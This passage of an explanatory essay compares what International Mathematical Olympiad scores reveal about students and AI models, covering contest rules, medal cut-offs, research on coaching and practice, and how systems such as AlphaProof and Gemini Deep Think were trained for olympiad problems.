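# How preparation affects what contest scores mean for people and for AI models

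## What does an olympiad score record?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six hard problems, each worth up to seven points. AI companies now run their models on the same problems and publish the scores. In July 2026, seven students scored 42 out of 42, as did models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English).

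When a student scores 42, most people conclude that the student is exceptionally good at mathematics and will probably go on to do well in it. The same score from a model is much harder to interpret. Both the student and the model prepared for olympiad problems, but in different ways and in very different amounts, and the score does not record that preparation.

### How the contest works

Seven countries took part in the first IMO, in Romania in 1959. In 2026, 117 took part in Shanghai, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Each country sends up to six students, all under 20 and not yet at university. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) set two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. Students work alone, with pens, rulers and compasses. They may not bring books, calculators or computers.

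The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and they have to be new. A country may not propose a problem that has appeared in another competition. The team leaders form the Jury, which picks the final six problems from a shortlist, and a leader who recognises a shortlisted problem has to tell the rest of the Jury. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest.

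Markers want a proof, not just an answer. The student's team leaders and coordinators provided by the host first assess each solution separately, using a marking scheme the Jury has approved. They then meet and agree on a whole-number score from 0 to 7. Evan Chen, who has worked as a coordinator, reports a running joke that these meetings are an "organized fight", with leaders as defence attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors, though they are friendlier than that.

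Partial credit is scarce. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in an essay written shortly before the 2025 contest that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. In 2026, for example, the six students on the British team received 36 marks between them, of which 21 were sevens, 13 were zeros or ones, and only two fell in between. An IMO total is therefore close to seven times the number of problems solved, and the scale is much coarser than its 43 possible scores make it seem.

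### What a medal adds to the score

The Regulations set no fixed pass mark for a medal. The Jury may give medals to no more than half of the contestants, unless two thirds of its members agree to exceed that, and must award gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about the top twelfth of contestants, which in 2026 meant 55 of 666.

Since 2015, the IMO Jury has debated and voted on medal boundaries using charts that show how many medals of each colour a choice would produce, but not the scores at which the boundaries would fall (Myers, 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*). This is meant to make it harder for leaders to vote in their own students' favour.

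A medal is thus a norm-referenced score, defined by rank among other test-takers and not by a fixed standard. The IMO's *Results* list the cut-offs for every year to 2025. A student with 28 points, the equivalent of four complete solutions, would have won gold in 2021 with four points to spare, bronze in 2022, and silver in 2024, one point short of gold. The 2021 paper was very hard, and its cut-offs were lower because contestants earned only 28% of the available points, against 48% in 2022.

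Even the rarity of a perfect score varies from year to year. In 1987, when the cut-off for gold was 42, 22 of the 237 contestants (9%) reached it, compared with 1% in 2026.

Ties distort medal counts further. In 2025, 46 students finished on exactly 35 points, so the Jury could give gold to all of them or to none. It chose all, and 72 of the 630 students (11%) won gold instead of 26.

### The AI results from 2024 to 2026

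Google DeepMind came close to gold in 2024 with two specialised systems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only Euclidean geometry, solved problem 4. Neither system solved problem 3 or 5, both in combinatorics. Some solutions took up to three days, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The four complete solutions earned 28 points, which headlines reported as a silver medal.

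A year later the best results came from large language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Google DeepMind's model (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*) and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI each solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, for 35 points. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score (Dawn, 2025). Instead of official markers, OpenAI used three former IMO medallists, who graded each proof independently and had to reach a unanimous verdict, according to its statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. People still held the top places that year, with five students scoring 42.

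The jump surprised careful observers. Epoch AI had estimated a 60% chance that some language model would solve three problems. Both models solved problem 3, though Epoch had given only a 5% chance that one would produce either a truly creative solution or any solution to problem 3 or 6.

The remaining gap closed in 2026, when Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 each scored 42, according to the Agence France-Presse report in GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had graded the AI solutions and that the rules allowed no human intervention during the test. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of a family of three models.

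These two companies were the first to announce scores, and the agency expected others might follow. Outside the official process, the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points.

| Year | AI systems | Problems solved | Points | Cut-off for gold | Students with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 28 | 29 | 58 of 609 |
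| 2025 | Gemini with Deep Think (Google DeepMind); experimental model (OpenAI) | 1 to 5 | 35 each | 35 | 72 of 630 |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei); dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | All six | 42 each | 29 | 55 of 666 |

Several systems have now scored 42, the maximum, so the exam can no longer distinguish between them. A model that barely solved all six problems would get the same score as one that could have solved sixty harder ones. The same is true of the seven students who scored 42.

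### What goes into the number

At least four things produce a score, and the total mixes them together.

One is general ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, including problems unlike any the solver has practised. Most people hope a contest measures this.

Another is preparation, meaning all the practice, teaching or training on a problem genre before the exam. A genre here is a family of problems that share topics, style and solution techniques, such as olympiad geometry. Preparation matters even on the easier problems, which Epoch AI's essay describes as needing little more than careful proof-writing and a command of an advanced, competition-oriented school curriculum. Someone who earns 14 points on problems 1 and 4 has mostly shown that they learned the curriculum. The harder problems add abstraction, originality and length, but knowledge can substitute for invention there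 too. One problem in the 2025 USAMO, the American national olympiad, was related to a specialised topic called Gabriel graphs. Epoch AI suggests that the setters probably did not expect any student to notice the connection, but language models did. Noticing it was not enough for them to solve the problem, but a similar connection might be enough on another problem, and the solution would earn the same marks as one based on a new idea.

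An olympiad score also depends on the exam conditions, which include time, tools, the number of attempts, computing power and outside help. Every student gets nine hours and no calculator, but an AI system's conditions can be very different, as they were for AlphaProof, which took three days.

Finally, a score reflects luck, which can matter a lot when there are only six problems. In 2026 one British student solved four problems completely, got nothing on problem 3 and got one point on problem 6. The total of 29 was exactly the cut-off for gold, so without that one point the student would have won silver. For AI systems, the choice of topics can matter more than stray points. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it based on the chance that the paper would have few hard combinatorics problems and the system could grind through it without any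 new capability. The result of a single submission also depends partly on luck, because models vary from one run to the next. Several could solve problem 4 of the 2025 USAMO, but none did so every time.

Years of olympiad practice might make a student better at mathematics in general, or only at olympiads. Improvement on one kind of task from practice on another is called transfer. The more transfer there is, the more a well-trained entrant's score reflects general ability.

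The mixture is less of a problem when comparing two students. They sat the same paper under the same conditions, so the conditions don't explain a difference in their scores. Their preparation may differ a great deal, but only within the limits of what a teenager can fit into a few years. A student and a model don't share the same test conditions or the same limits on preparation, so their equal totals can come from quite different mixtures.

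### Three claims that a score might support

People use olympiad scores to argue for at least three different conclusions, often without saying which.

The most modest claim is that the system can solve problems of this kind. A good score supports this almost directly, since the proofs exist and competent people have checked them. Heavy preparation does not weaken the claim, because it concerns only whether the system has the skill, not how it acquired it. Some doubt remains about reliability, as six problems from one year are a small sample. Das's verdict that the frontier of AI has "moved well past IMO math" is a claim of this sort, and six perfect scores in one summer are good evidence for it.

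It is easy to go further and claim that the system is as able as a medallist. OpenAI's 2025 statement described its model as writing arguments "at the level of human mathematicians". Agence France-Presse also inferred ability from scores, but in the other direction. Looking back on 2025, it wrote that the models "could not match the abilities" of the five students with full marks, although the scores differed by only one problem. Inferring equal ability from equal scores requires assuming that preparation, conditions and luck contributed about equally on both sides, or correcting for them. Medals make the comparison harder. Epoch AI points out that because only the students' results set the cut-off, an AI gold means something very different when the paper happens to suit machines and trouble people than when the reverse is true.

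The third claim is that the system will do well at research or other demanding work. This depends on predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a later or different performance that people care about. Predictive validity is a property of a score in a particular population, not of the exam itself. Even if medals turned out to forecast research success among teenagers, that would not establish that they forecast anything for language models, which reach the same score in a different way. A model might be worse at research than its olympiad score suggests, or considerably better.

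How a system got its points therefore affects what they can predict. OpenAI stressed that its 2025 result came from general-purpose methods and not from "narrow, task-specific methodology". If that is right, there is some reason to expect the system to do well at other work, though the result doesn't measure this. AlphaGeometry 2, by contrast, works only in a special language for Euclidean geometry, so its solution to problem 4 in 2024 is no evidence about its ability in algebra. Most of the students also solved that problem, and a teacher could reasonably take a student's seven points on it as a hint that the student is good at algebra too.

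## How do human contestants train, and what does coaching add?

School mathematics is poor preparation for the IMO. Most schools teach almost no combinatorics or number theory, two of the contest's four subjects, so contestants learn them elsewhere, and many spend years doing so. Coaches can describe their methods in detail, but how much this training adds to a contestant's score is harder to establish, and the best measurements of coaching's effect come from other tests.

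### From a school test to the national team

Most countries pick their team through a series of contests. In the United States, the series begins with the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), whose main exam, the AMC 12, has 25 multiple-choice questions. *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement* (Ellison and Swanson, 2016) reports that about 100,000 students took it in 2007. About 8,000 of them went on to a harder exam, about 500 to the USAMO, and about 50 to a summer camp, from which the organisers chose the six team members.

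Other countries differ in how many students take part. In Brazil, some 18 million students enter a national olympiad for public schools (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024, *Finding Young Einsteins*), while elsewhere only small groups of enthusiasts may take part.

Each qualifying round for the IMO gives students practice for the next one and a reason to practise. The students who get through every round differ from their classmates in talent, training and enthusiasm, so comparing IMO contestants with ordinary students can't show how much of the difference is due to training.

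### A contestant's training

Evan Chen, who competed for Taiwan at the 2014 IMO, now runs a training programme and teaches at the American summer camp. In *Math Contest FAQs*, he tells beginners to work through a standard textbook and some old contest papers without a time limit, and to read the solution if they still can't solve a problem after an hour.

More advanced students follow much the same routine with harder problems. Chen sums up his advice as doing lots of problems just above one's current ability and spending some time on reflection. He suggests spending at least an hour on an olympiad problem, and continuing as long as new ideas keep coming.

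Students can train on decades of archived past papers and on handouts that coaches publish about single techniques. One of Chen's handouts explains directed angles, a way of measuring angles that lets one proof cover different versions of a diagram. Students can solve many problems with a fairly short list of techniques. Chen thinks the first three chapters of his geometry textbook, on basic tools such as angle chasing, are enough for most IMO geometry problems outside the two hardest positions on the paper.

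Contest problems seem to have changed in response to contestants' training. Chen says that problems from 2000 to 2010 may suit beginners better than later ones because, on average, they require less training and background knowledge.

Contestants also practise writing up their solutions. Chen requires his students to record at least the main idea of each solution and encourages them to write full proofs, because he often finds a mistake in his own solution only when he writes it up. He advises students who are new to proofs to read official solutions, write their own, and ask a mentor or an online forum for feedback.

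A good coach can also recognise a hopeless approach long before the student would. In *How to make the most out of MOP* (2025), a blog post signed vEnhance, Chen recalls a 2016 problem on which many students tried to prove that, for every whole number n, at least a third of the numbers from 1 to n share no factor with n other than 1. The claim is false, since only eight of the first 30 numbers meet that condition for n = 30, and the proportion can fall as low as you like if n has enough different prime factors. Chen says any expert would see this at a glance. He would interrupt a student who tried it, to show that experience is enough to rule the claim out.

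The American camp, known as MOP, lasts three weeks. Every two days the students sit a full mock exam of four and a half hours, which the staff mark within about 30 hours. The 2025 timetable had eight of these exams. Chen doesn't expect the camp to transform anyone, since even seventeen hours of mathematics a day for three weeks would come to less than an hour a day over a year. He thinks the classes are more useful for showing students a way of thinking that they can develop over the following months.

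Some preparation concerns the exam itself. Problem numbers are an unreliable guide to difficulty, so Chen often suggests that students begin with 20 minutes on each of the three problems, in reverse order, before deciding where to spend the rest of their time. He recommends rest in the week before the exam.

In *Personal FAQs*, Chen very roughly guesses that he trained 10 to 20 hours a week, not counting time spent thinking about problems on the bus. He began training seriously in the 2009–10 school year, so at that rate he would have trained for something like 2,500 to 5,000 hours by the 2014 IMO. By 2013 he could look at a contest problem and basically know within a minute or two how to solve it.

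All of this is one successful coach's testimony, and students who trained the same way without success rarely write advice pages. Chen acknowledges how little anyone knows. In *Math contest platitudes, v3* (2019), he told students to stop looking for the "right" training, and he now compares predicting a student's improvement to predicting the stock market.

Testimony like Chen's, which has no control group, also can't show how much each part of coaching helps. A coached student learns theorems and problem-solving heuristics, such as trying small cases first, but also practices exams and makes ambitious friends. To measure what any of these adds, a researcher would have to give it to some students and withhold it from others of similar ability, ideally at random.

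### Why some schools produce so many high scorers

Ellison and Swanson compared 1,984 public high schools that offered the AMC 12 in 2007, leaving out magnet schools and others with programmes likely to attract gifted students from outside the area. They counted the students at each school who scored at least 100, which requires about 14 correct answers in 75 minutes. They consider this roughly as hard as getting a perfect 800 on the maths section of the SAT, a test for admission to American colleges. The average school had 0.8 students who reached 100.

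Family background explains part of the variation between schools. Schools had about 7% more high scorers for each extra percentage point of local adults with a graduate degree. But schools with similar demographics still differed by far more than chance would produce. At Vestavia Hills High School in Alabama, for example, the statistical model predicted 1.6 high scorers, but there were 19.

A gap like that might have little to do with the school. Parents of gifted children may cluster in certain districts in ways that census data don't capture. If that were the main explanation, perfect maths scores on the SAT and ACT should be similarly clustered, but they are much less so.

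| Rate of producing high scorers, relative to similar schools | Schools, by AMC 12 scores of 100 or more | Schools, by perfect SAT or ACT maths scores |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half the average | 32% | 14% |
| More than twice the average | 11% | 2% |
| More than five times the average | 1% | 0.02% |

Ellison and Swanson estimate from this comparison that unmeasured differences in the student population account for at most 32% of the unexplained variation in AMC results. They assume such differences affect both tests about equally. The estimate would be too low if some parents care specifically about contest mathematics and teach it at home.

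Some schools may persuade more of their good students to enter. To check, Ellison and Swanson looked at students who scored at least 120, reasoning that such strong students are unlikely to skip the contest. For instance, all 30 students who won prizes or honourable mentions in Georgia's state contest that year had taken the AMC 12. The differences between schools were even larger at this level.

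Good schools might also produce more high scorers by raising everyone's scores slightly, because small shifts have large effects at the extremes. If scores follow a bell curve and a school raises all of them by a quarter of a standard deviation, the share of students more than three standard deviations above the old average rises from about 1.3 per thousand to 3. But when Ellison and Swanson adjusted for each school's average SAT and ACT scores, most of the variation between schools in high scorers remained. The successful schools seem to do something that helps their strongest students in particular.

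Most of the clustering also persisted from 2003 to 2007 in the 1,606 schools with results for both years, even though almost none of the 2007 students were in high school in 2003. One group of gifted friends who spurred each other on can't explain that, but a tradition handed down from one year group to the next might.

Ellison and Swanson also looked informally at the 20 schools that most exceeded expectations. Eight had a maths teacher with a reputation beyond the school, compared with none of 20 similar schools. At Lincoln East in Nebraska, Leona Penner taught the top students every year from seventh to tenth grade for over 40 years. Vestavia Hills offered an extra maths class every day before school or at lunch. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the search for well-known teachers relied partly on awards and press coverage, which winning teams attract.

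Several studies of selective schools and gifted programmes have found no benefit for students who only just got in. Ellison and Swanson don't think this contradicts their results, since those studies concern students at the admission cut-off and mostly use less demanding tests.

Many students who didn't score highly on the AMC 12 probably could have in a different environment, although students weren't assigned to schools at random and the AMC 12 is several rounds below the IMO. A high score is therefore good evidence of both ability and preparation, but a low score is much weaker evidence about ability, especially if the student's school has no tradition of entering contests.

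### What coaching adds on admissions tests

Researchers have measured coaching more directly on the SAT and ACT. The results depend heavily on what they compare.

In 2017 the College Board, which runs the SAT, reported that six to eight hours on a free online course was associated with a gain of 90 points out of a maximum of 1600, and 20 hours with a gain of 115. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025), a review of the evidence on test preparation, points out that these gains are simply the differences between students' scores on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the test, and their last SAT. A 2020 follow-up compared students who had used the course for at least six hours with students who hadn't used it, and found a difference of 21 points. The difference was 39 points for the small group who had also followed one of the recommended study practices.

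Raw score gains overstate the effect of coaching because students keep learning mathematics at school between the two tests and are more familiar with the format the second time. Students who had an unusually bad day on the first test are also more likely to sign up for a course, and they would probably have done better the next time without it.

Luck has the opposite effect on top scorers. Ellison and Swanson report that only 15% of students who retake the maths SAT after scoring 800 get 800 again, and that the average retake score is 752. Many of these students had needed some luck to get through the first test without a mistake, and presumably they hadn't forgotten any mathematics before the second.

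Comparing coached students with uncoached ones removes some of these problems but introduces another, because students choose whether to be coached. *Full Matching in an Observational Study of Coaching for the SAT* estimated each student's probability of being coached from their background, and the two groups started 1.1 standard deviations apart on this measure. Matching similar students almost eliminated the gap, but matching can only balance what researchers have measured, and a student's determination is hard to measure.

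Estimates are smaller with controls of this kind. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, surveyed more than 4,000 students, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school. They estimated that coaching added 13 to 18 points in maths, according to Briggs in *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*. The matching study found a somewhat larger effect. In a separate commentary, Briggs cites an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which uncontrolled studies gave estimates four to five times as large as controlled ones.

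Randomised trials give clearer evidence of coaching's effect, but there are few of them, and most are old or small. Brookings describes one from the early 1990s in which ten weeks of test strategies and ACT practice questions, built into ordinary maths lessons, improved scores substantially. A nine-week computerised course later that decade had no statistically significant effect on SAT scores, though the sample was small. ACT's own trial of its online course also found no benefit, but more than half of the students with free access never used it, and the rest used it for an average of 2.1 hours. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering the course and is a poor guide to the effect of taking it.

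Intensive private tutoring is the form of preparation for these tests that most resembles an olympiad student's work with a coach, but Brookings found no rigorous studies of it. We also shouldn't treat a gain of 20 or 30 SAT points as typical of what olympiad training can do, because the SAT covers mathematics that students have mostly met at school, and SAT courses last hours or weeks. Olympiad students learn whole subjects from scratch over several years.

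### What repetition adds

People improve on many tests just by taking them again. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, covering 134,436 people, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to lift someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The gain was larger when people also received coaching, and when they retook the identical test.

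Changing the questions reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reports average gains of about 0.4 standard deviations on an identical test and a little over 0.2 on an alternate version. But if the new questions differ from the old ones only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as on the identical test. The IMO requires new problems, but a problem that is new to every contestant can still have the same underlying structure as one in a training archive. The benefit of past papers probably depends on how often that happens.

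Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, discuss why scores might rise on a retest. The person's underlying ability might have improved, though they consider this unlikely after retesting alone. Anxiety and unfamiliarity might have lowered the first score. Or the person might have learned strategies that work on that particular test, in which case it is unclear whether the gain carries over to anything else.

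In an analysis of 68 studies, test scores kept rising until the fourth attempt. If olympiad exams follow a similar pattern, the eight mock exams at one American camp would be enough for a contestant to get all the gains that come from familiarity alone. Nearly all serious contestants have had that much practice, so familiarity can't explain much of the difference between them.

### How much practice explains

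Psychologists have argued for decades about whether longer and better practice can explain such differences. In 1993 K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported that the most accomplished young musicians they studied had practiced alone for around 10,000 hours by early adulthood, thousands more than less accomplished groups. They concluded that differences in deliberate practice, their term for structured activity designed to improve performance, could largely explain differences in achievement.

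*Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara and colleagues, 2014) tested this claim with a meta-analysis of 88 studies. After a correction, practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall, according to *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020). The figure was 24% for games such as chess, 23% for music and 20% for sports, but only 5% for education and 1% for professions.

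These percentages are squared correlations. In one study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, for example, the correlation between practice and rating was 0.42, so practice explained about 18% of the variance in ratings. Players who had reached master level said they had needed anywhere from about 3,000 to 23,600 hours of practice to get there.

The 14% refers to differences in skill between people, not to the share of any one person's skill that comes from practice. One person can improve enormously with training. Hambrick and colleagues describe a student who could repeat 7 random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. If everyone in a group had practised equally, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if none of them could have managed without it. Among elite athletes, who have all trained a great deal, practice explained 1% of the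 differences. It could easily explain as little among IMO contestants.

Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis counted the wrong activities. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he and Kyle Harwell argued that it replaced the original definition of deliberate practice with a more general description. They reanalysed only the studies that met stricter criteria and found that practice explained over 50% of the variance after correction for measurement error. Ericsson repeated that figure in a 2020 reply, *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*. He added that Macnamara and Hambrick had themselves co-written an analysis in which practice-related variables explained over half of the variance in peak chess ratings.

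Hambrick and colleagues respond that the criteria did change. At one point Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited as evidence for his theory and some he had co-written. They also show that his published definitions are inconsistent about whether a teacher has to design the practice.

They make the stronger argument about consistency, but a strict definition of practice isn't unreasonable. An hour with a coach who spots a false lemma probably helps more than an hour of solving easy problems, so a study that counts both as practice will tend to underestimate the effect of good training. However, neither side's correlations establish causes. Students who improve quickly may enjoy practice more and so do more of it, which would mean that some of the apparent effect of practice is due to talent.

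A recent analysis in *Science* by Macnamara, Hambrick and others compared world-class adult performers in fields such as sport, chess and classical music with people one level below them. The world-class group had often started later, practised less in their own discipline and more in others, and peaked later, according to Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*. Edson Filho, a performance psychologist who wasn't involved, notes that gymnasts and some other athletes peak much earlier, and that the analysis leaves out money and coaching.

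The finding may also partly reflect selection, because everyone in the comparison was already extremely good. Someone who reaches that level with less practice probably has more of something else, such as talent, so less practice could go with greater eventual success even if every hour of practice helped. And the finding is about peak performance in adulthood, whereas everyone at the IMO is under 20. The early specialisers in the analysis did very well for their age, which is enough to win a contest for teenagers.

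## How are models trained for the same problems?

AI companies publish much less about how they train models than coaches do about how they train contestants. The best-documented olympiad system, AlphaProof, trained on about a million problems, probably hundreds of times as many as any contestant attempts. The companies whose models scored 42 in 2026 gave no comparable figure when they announced their results.

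### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Developers don't need to pick out olympiad material for this stage, because a broad sample of the public web will contain many contest archives and forum threads full of solutions.

Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of worked solutions. This is a little like a student reading official solutions, except that the model is trained to reproduce them step by step.

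In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Because the model makes so many attempts, developers prefer problems that a computer can mark. Some of these problems have a single number as the answer. For programming contest problems, the computer runs the model's program on hidden test cases, and for proofs written in Lean, it checks every step.

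Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to mark automatically, since a correct final answer doesn't show that the argument is sound. OpenAI's 2025 IMO team worked on this problem. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei says that improvement on "hard-to-verify tasks" was the early sign that excited the team. The team has not explained how it graded the proofs during training.

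Developers can also create practice material, for example by asking another model to simplify or generalise a known problem. Finally, they can help the model during the test, such as with sample solutions, hints, or a procedure for choosing among its answers.

Some developers now use nearly all of these methods for a single contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system built for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. Its developers collected many contest problems, generated synthetic reasoning for them, fine-tuned a model on both, and then used reinforcement learning with rewards based on running the model's code. During the exam, a procedure called GenCorrect refines the answers over several rounds. The paper notes that existing systems are often closed, or change the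 training data, model size and exam-time computing power all at once. This prevents outsiders from telling how much of a score came from preparation.

### AlphaProof's million problems

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof in unusual detail in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They report that its network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, which it went through roughly 50 times. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,700 years to read that much text once.

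The network then learned to write Lean through fine-tuning on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, a public library of formalised mathematics. Each example paired the state of an unfinished proof with the command a human used next. The developers also wrote about 100 elementary theorems and some reusable commands that suited olympiad problems and were missing from Mathlib, much as a coach might write a handout on a useful technique.

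The system could learn only so much by imitation, because few olympiad problems exist in Lean. The developers therefore fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand, and expanded these to about 70,000 examples by keeping machine translations that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to a human one. The fine-tuned model then turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

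The practice problems were less varied than the larger number suggests, because there were about 80 versions of each source problem on average. Many of these versions were mistranslations. On a test set of 50 IMO problems, the translator was right on its first attempt 60% of the time. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could practise by proving or disproving it.

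AlphaProof then practised on these statements. Its network generated possible next steps and estimated how many more steps the proof would need, and a search program used both to choose which lines of argument to explore. The network learned from proofs that Lean verified, and the system discarded failed attempts.

A scheduling program chose the problems, giving priority to new ones and to those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It spent less effort on problems AlphaProof always or never solved. This resembles Evan Chen's advice to work just above one's current ability, but AlphaProof trained this way on 80 million statements, with a perfectly reliable check on every attempt.

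This practice took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip, for about 220 years. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU days. Hubert and colleagues say that training on this scale is likely beyond most academic research groups.

The practice helped with problems that were not in the training set. The researchers tested AlphaProof on formal-imo, a public dataset of 258 past IMO problems that covers every subject except geometry, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Its success rate on both rose throughout training. By the end, it could solve about 30% of the IMO problems with a brief search, which earlier versions couldn't do even with far more searching.

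### Practising on the exam problem

AlphaProof also used test-time reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to separate preparing for an exam from sitting it. For each hard problem, Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants in Lean, including special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. It worked from 791 examples of a problem paired with a variant. The system then used the most promising variants to generate more, for up to 15 rounds.

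A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the original problem and all its variants together. As it learned to prove the easier variants, it could pick up techniques that worked on the original. Hubert and colleagues compare this with George Pólya's advice in *How to Solve It* to solve a related, simpler problem first.

The table below shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing per problem. These amounts do not include the earlier training.

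| Method and average computing per problem | Past IMO problems (formal-imo) | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof trained on variants of each of the three problems it solved at the 2024 IMO, taking two to three days per problem. A student can also try special cases and simpler versions during the exam, but only a handful. To get comparable help, the student would have to take the problem home, receive hundreds of thousands of related exercises written for that problem alone, and return a few days later.

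We should therefore be careful when using AlphaProof's silver-medal score to judge its training. After the main training, the system could quickly solve a third of past IMO problems, but its three solutions in 2024 also depended on further training that began after the developers had seen the exam.

Even with practice on variants, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of the past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, correctly translating only a third of the test problems in that subject on its first attempt, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to practice on. Combinatorics might also be harder for AlphaProof, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

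### What Google gave Gemini in 2025

The Gemini model that scored 35 points in 2025 needed no translation into Lean and finished within the students' time limit, but Google had still prepared it for this kind of mathematics. Luong and Lockhart describe three kinds of help:

- New reinforcement learning techniques, which could make use of more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.
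- Access to "a curated corpus of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems".
- General hints and tips on how to approach IMO problems, which Google added to the model's instructions.

Google did not give the size of the corpus, publish its contents or say exactly what "access" meant. The model might have read selected solutions during the exam, which would be like letting a student bring in a folder of worked examples. In the announcement, Google thanked 50 experts by name for "providing data and evaluations", so the preparation evidently involved a good deal of human work, but Google did not say how much of the data they wrote.

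The corpus and the hints may not have mattered much. Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that a Deep Think system with neither IMO material nor IMO-specific instructions could reach the same gold-medal score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. If so, the model didn't need the help to solve five of the six problems, and it failed to solve the sixth even with the help. The help could still have made the five solutions more reliable, because IMO scores are too coarse to show such an improvement.

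We also can't tell from Ramasesh's statement how the model would have done without the extra reinforcement learning. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.5% of the points on the same paper, or about 13 out of 42. But the two versions differed in thinking time and the ability to explore several solutions at once, as well as in training, so the gap of about 22 points does not measure the effect of preparation.

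The IMO's review can't settle the question either, because its coordinators checked only the answers, not the model or how Google had produced it.

### OpenAI's general-purpose model

OpenAI says it did not build its 2025 model for the IMO. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers on the core team, told Sequoia Capital that "there's nothing that's very bespoke to IMO here". Noam Brown, another member, contrasted the project with his earlier work on poker and the board game Diplomacy, where he had spent years on a system that could do only one task. The final stage of work for the IMO lasted about two months. However, the ideas behind it had begun to come together about six months earlier, and the team relied on the work of many colleagues.

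These statements are mainly about methods, and a general method can still use a lot of mathematical data. Brown also wrote in 2025 that the preceding months' work had involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality maths data, which OpenAI would also use for later models. Similarly, a student who takes an excellent general maths course with many olympiad problems hasn't trained only for the IMO but is still prepared for it.

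OpenAI hasn't said how many olympiad problems were in that data. According to The Decoder, the company also gave no details of the model's architecture or the resources it used. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team probably couldn't say much about how several copies of the model had worked in parallel.

Wei said the model did even better on Putnam problems than on IMO problems in OpenAI's own tests. He attributed this to the Putnam allowing less time per problem and relying more on knowledge. The result is useful evidence that the model's skill wasn't confined to one contest, but the Putnam also has short, self-contained proof problems and a public archive.

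Evidence suggests that neither company trained a model just for the IMO in 2025, but there is much less evidence that olympiad practice was unimportant.

### Contest strategies and general training in programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, a general reasoning model, with o1-ioi, a version of it specialised for the 2024 IOI, and with o3, a later model that used no hand-built contest strategy.

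OpenAI made o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The training also covered writing C++ and producing answers in the format the IOI requires.

The researchers then designed a strategy for the contest. IOI problems consist of subtasks that earn separate points, so they split up each problem and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. They ran the programs on test inputs the model had also generated, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. They used a scoring formula to rank the groups and choose which programs to submit, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. The researchers tuned the formula's weights by simulating submissions to previous years' IOI problems.

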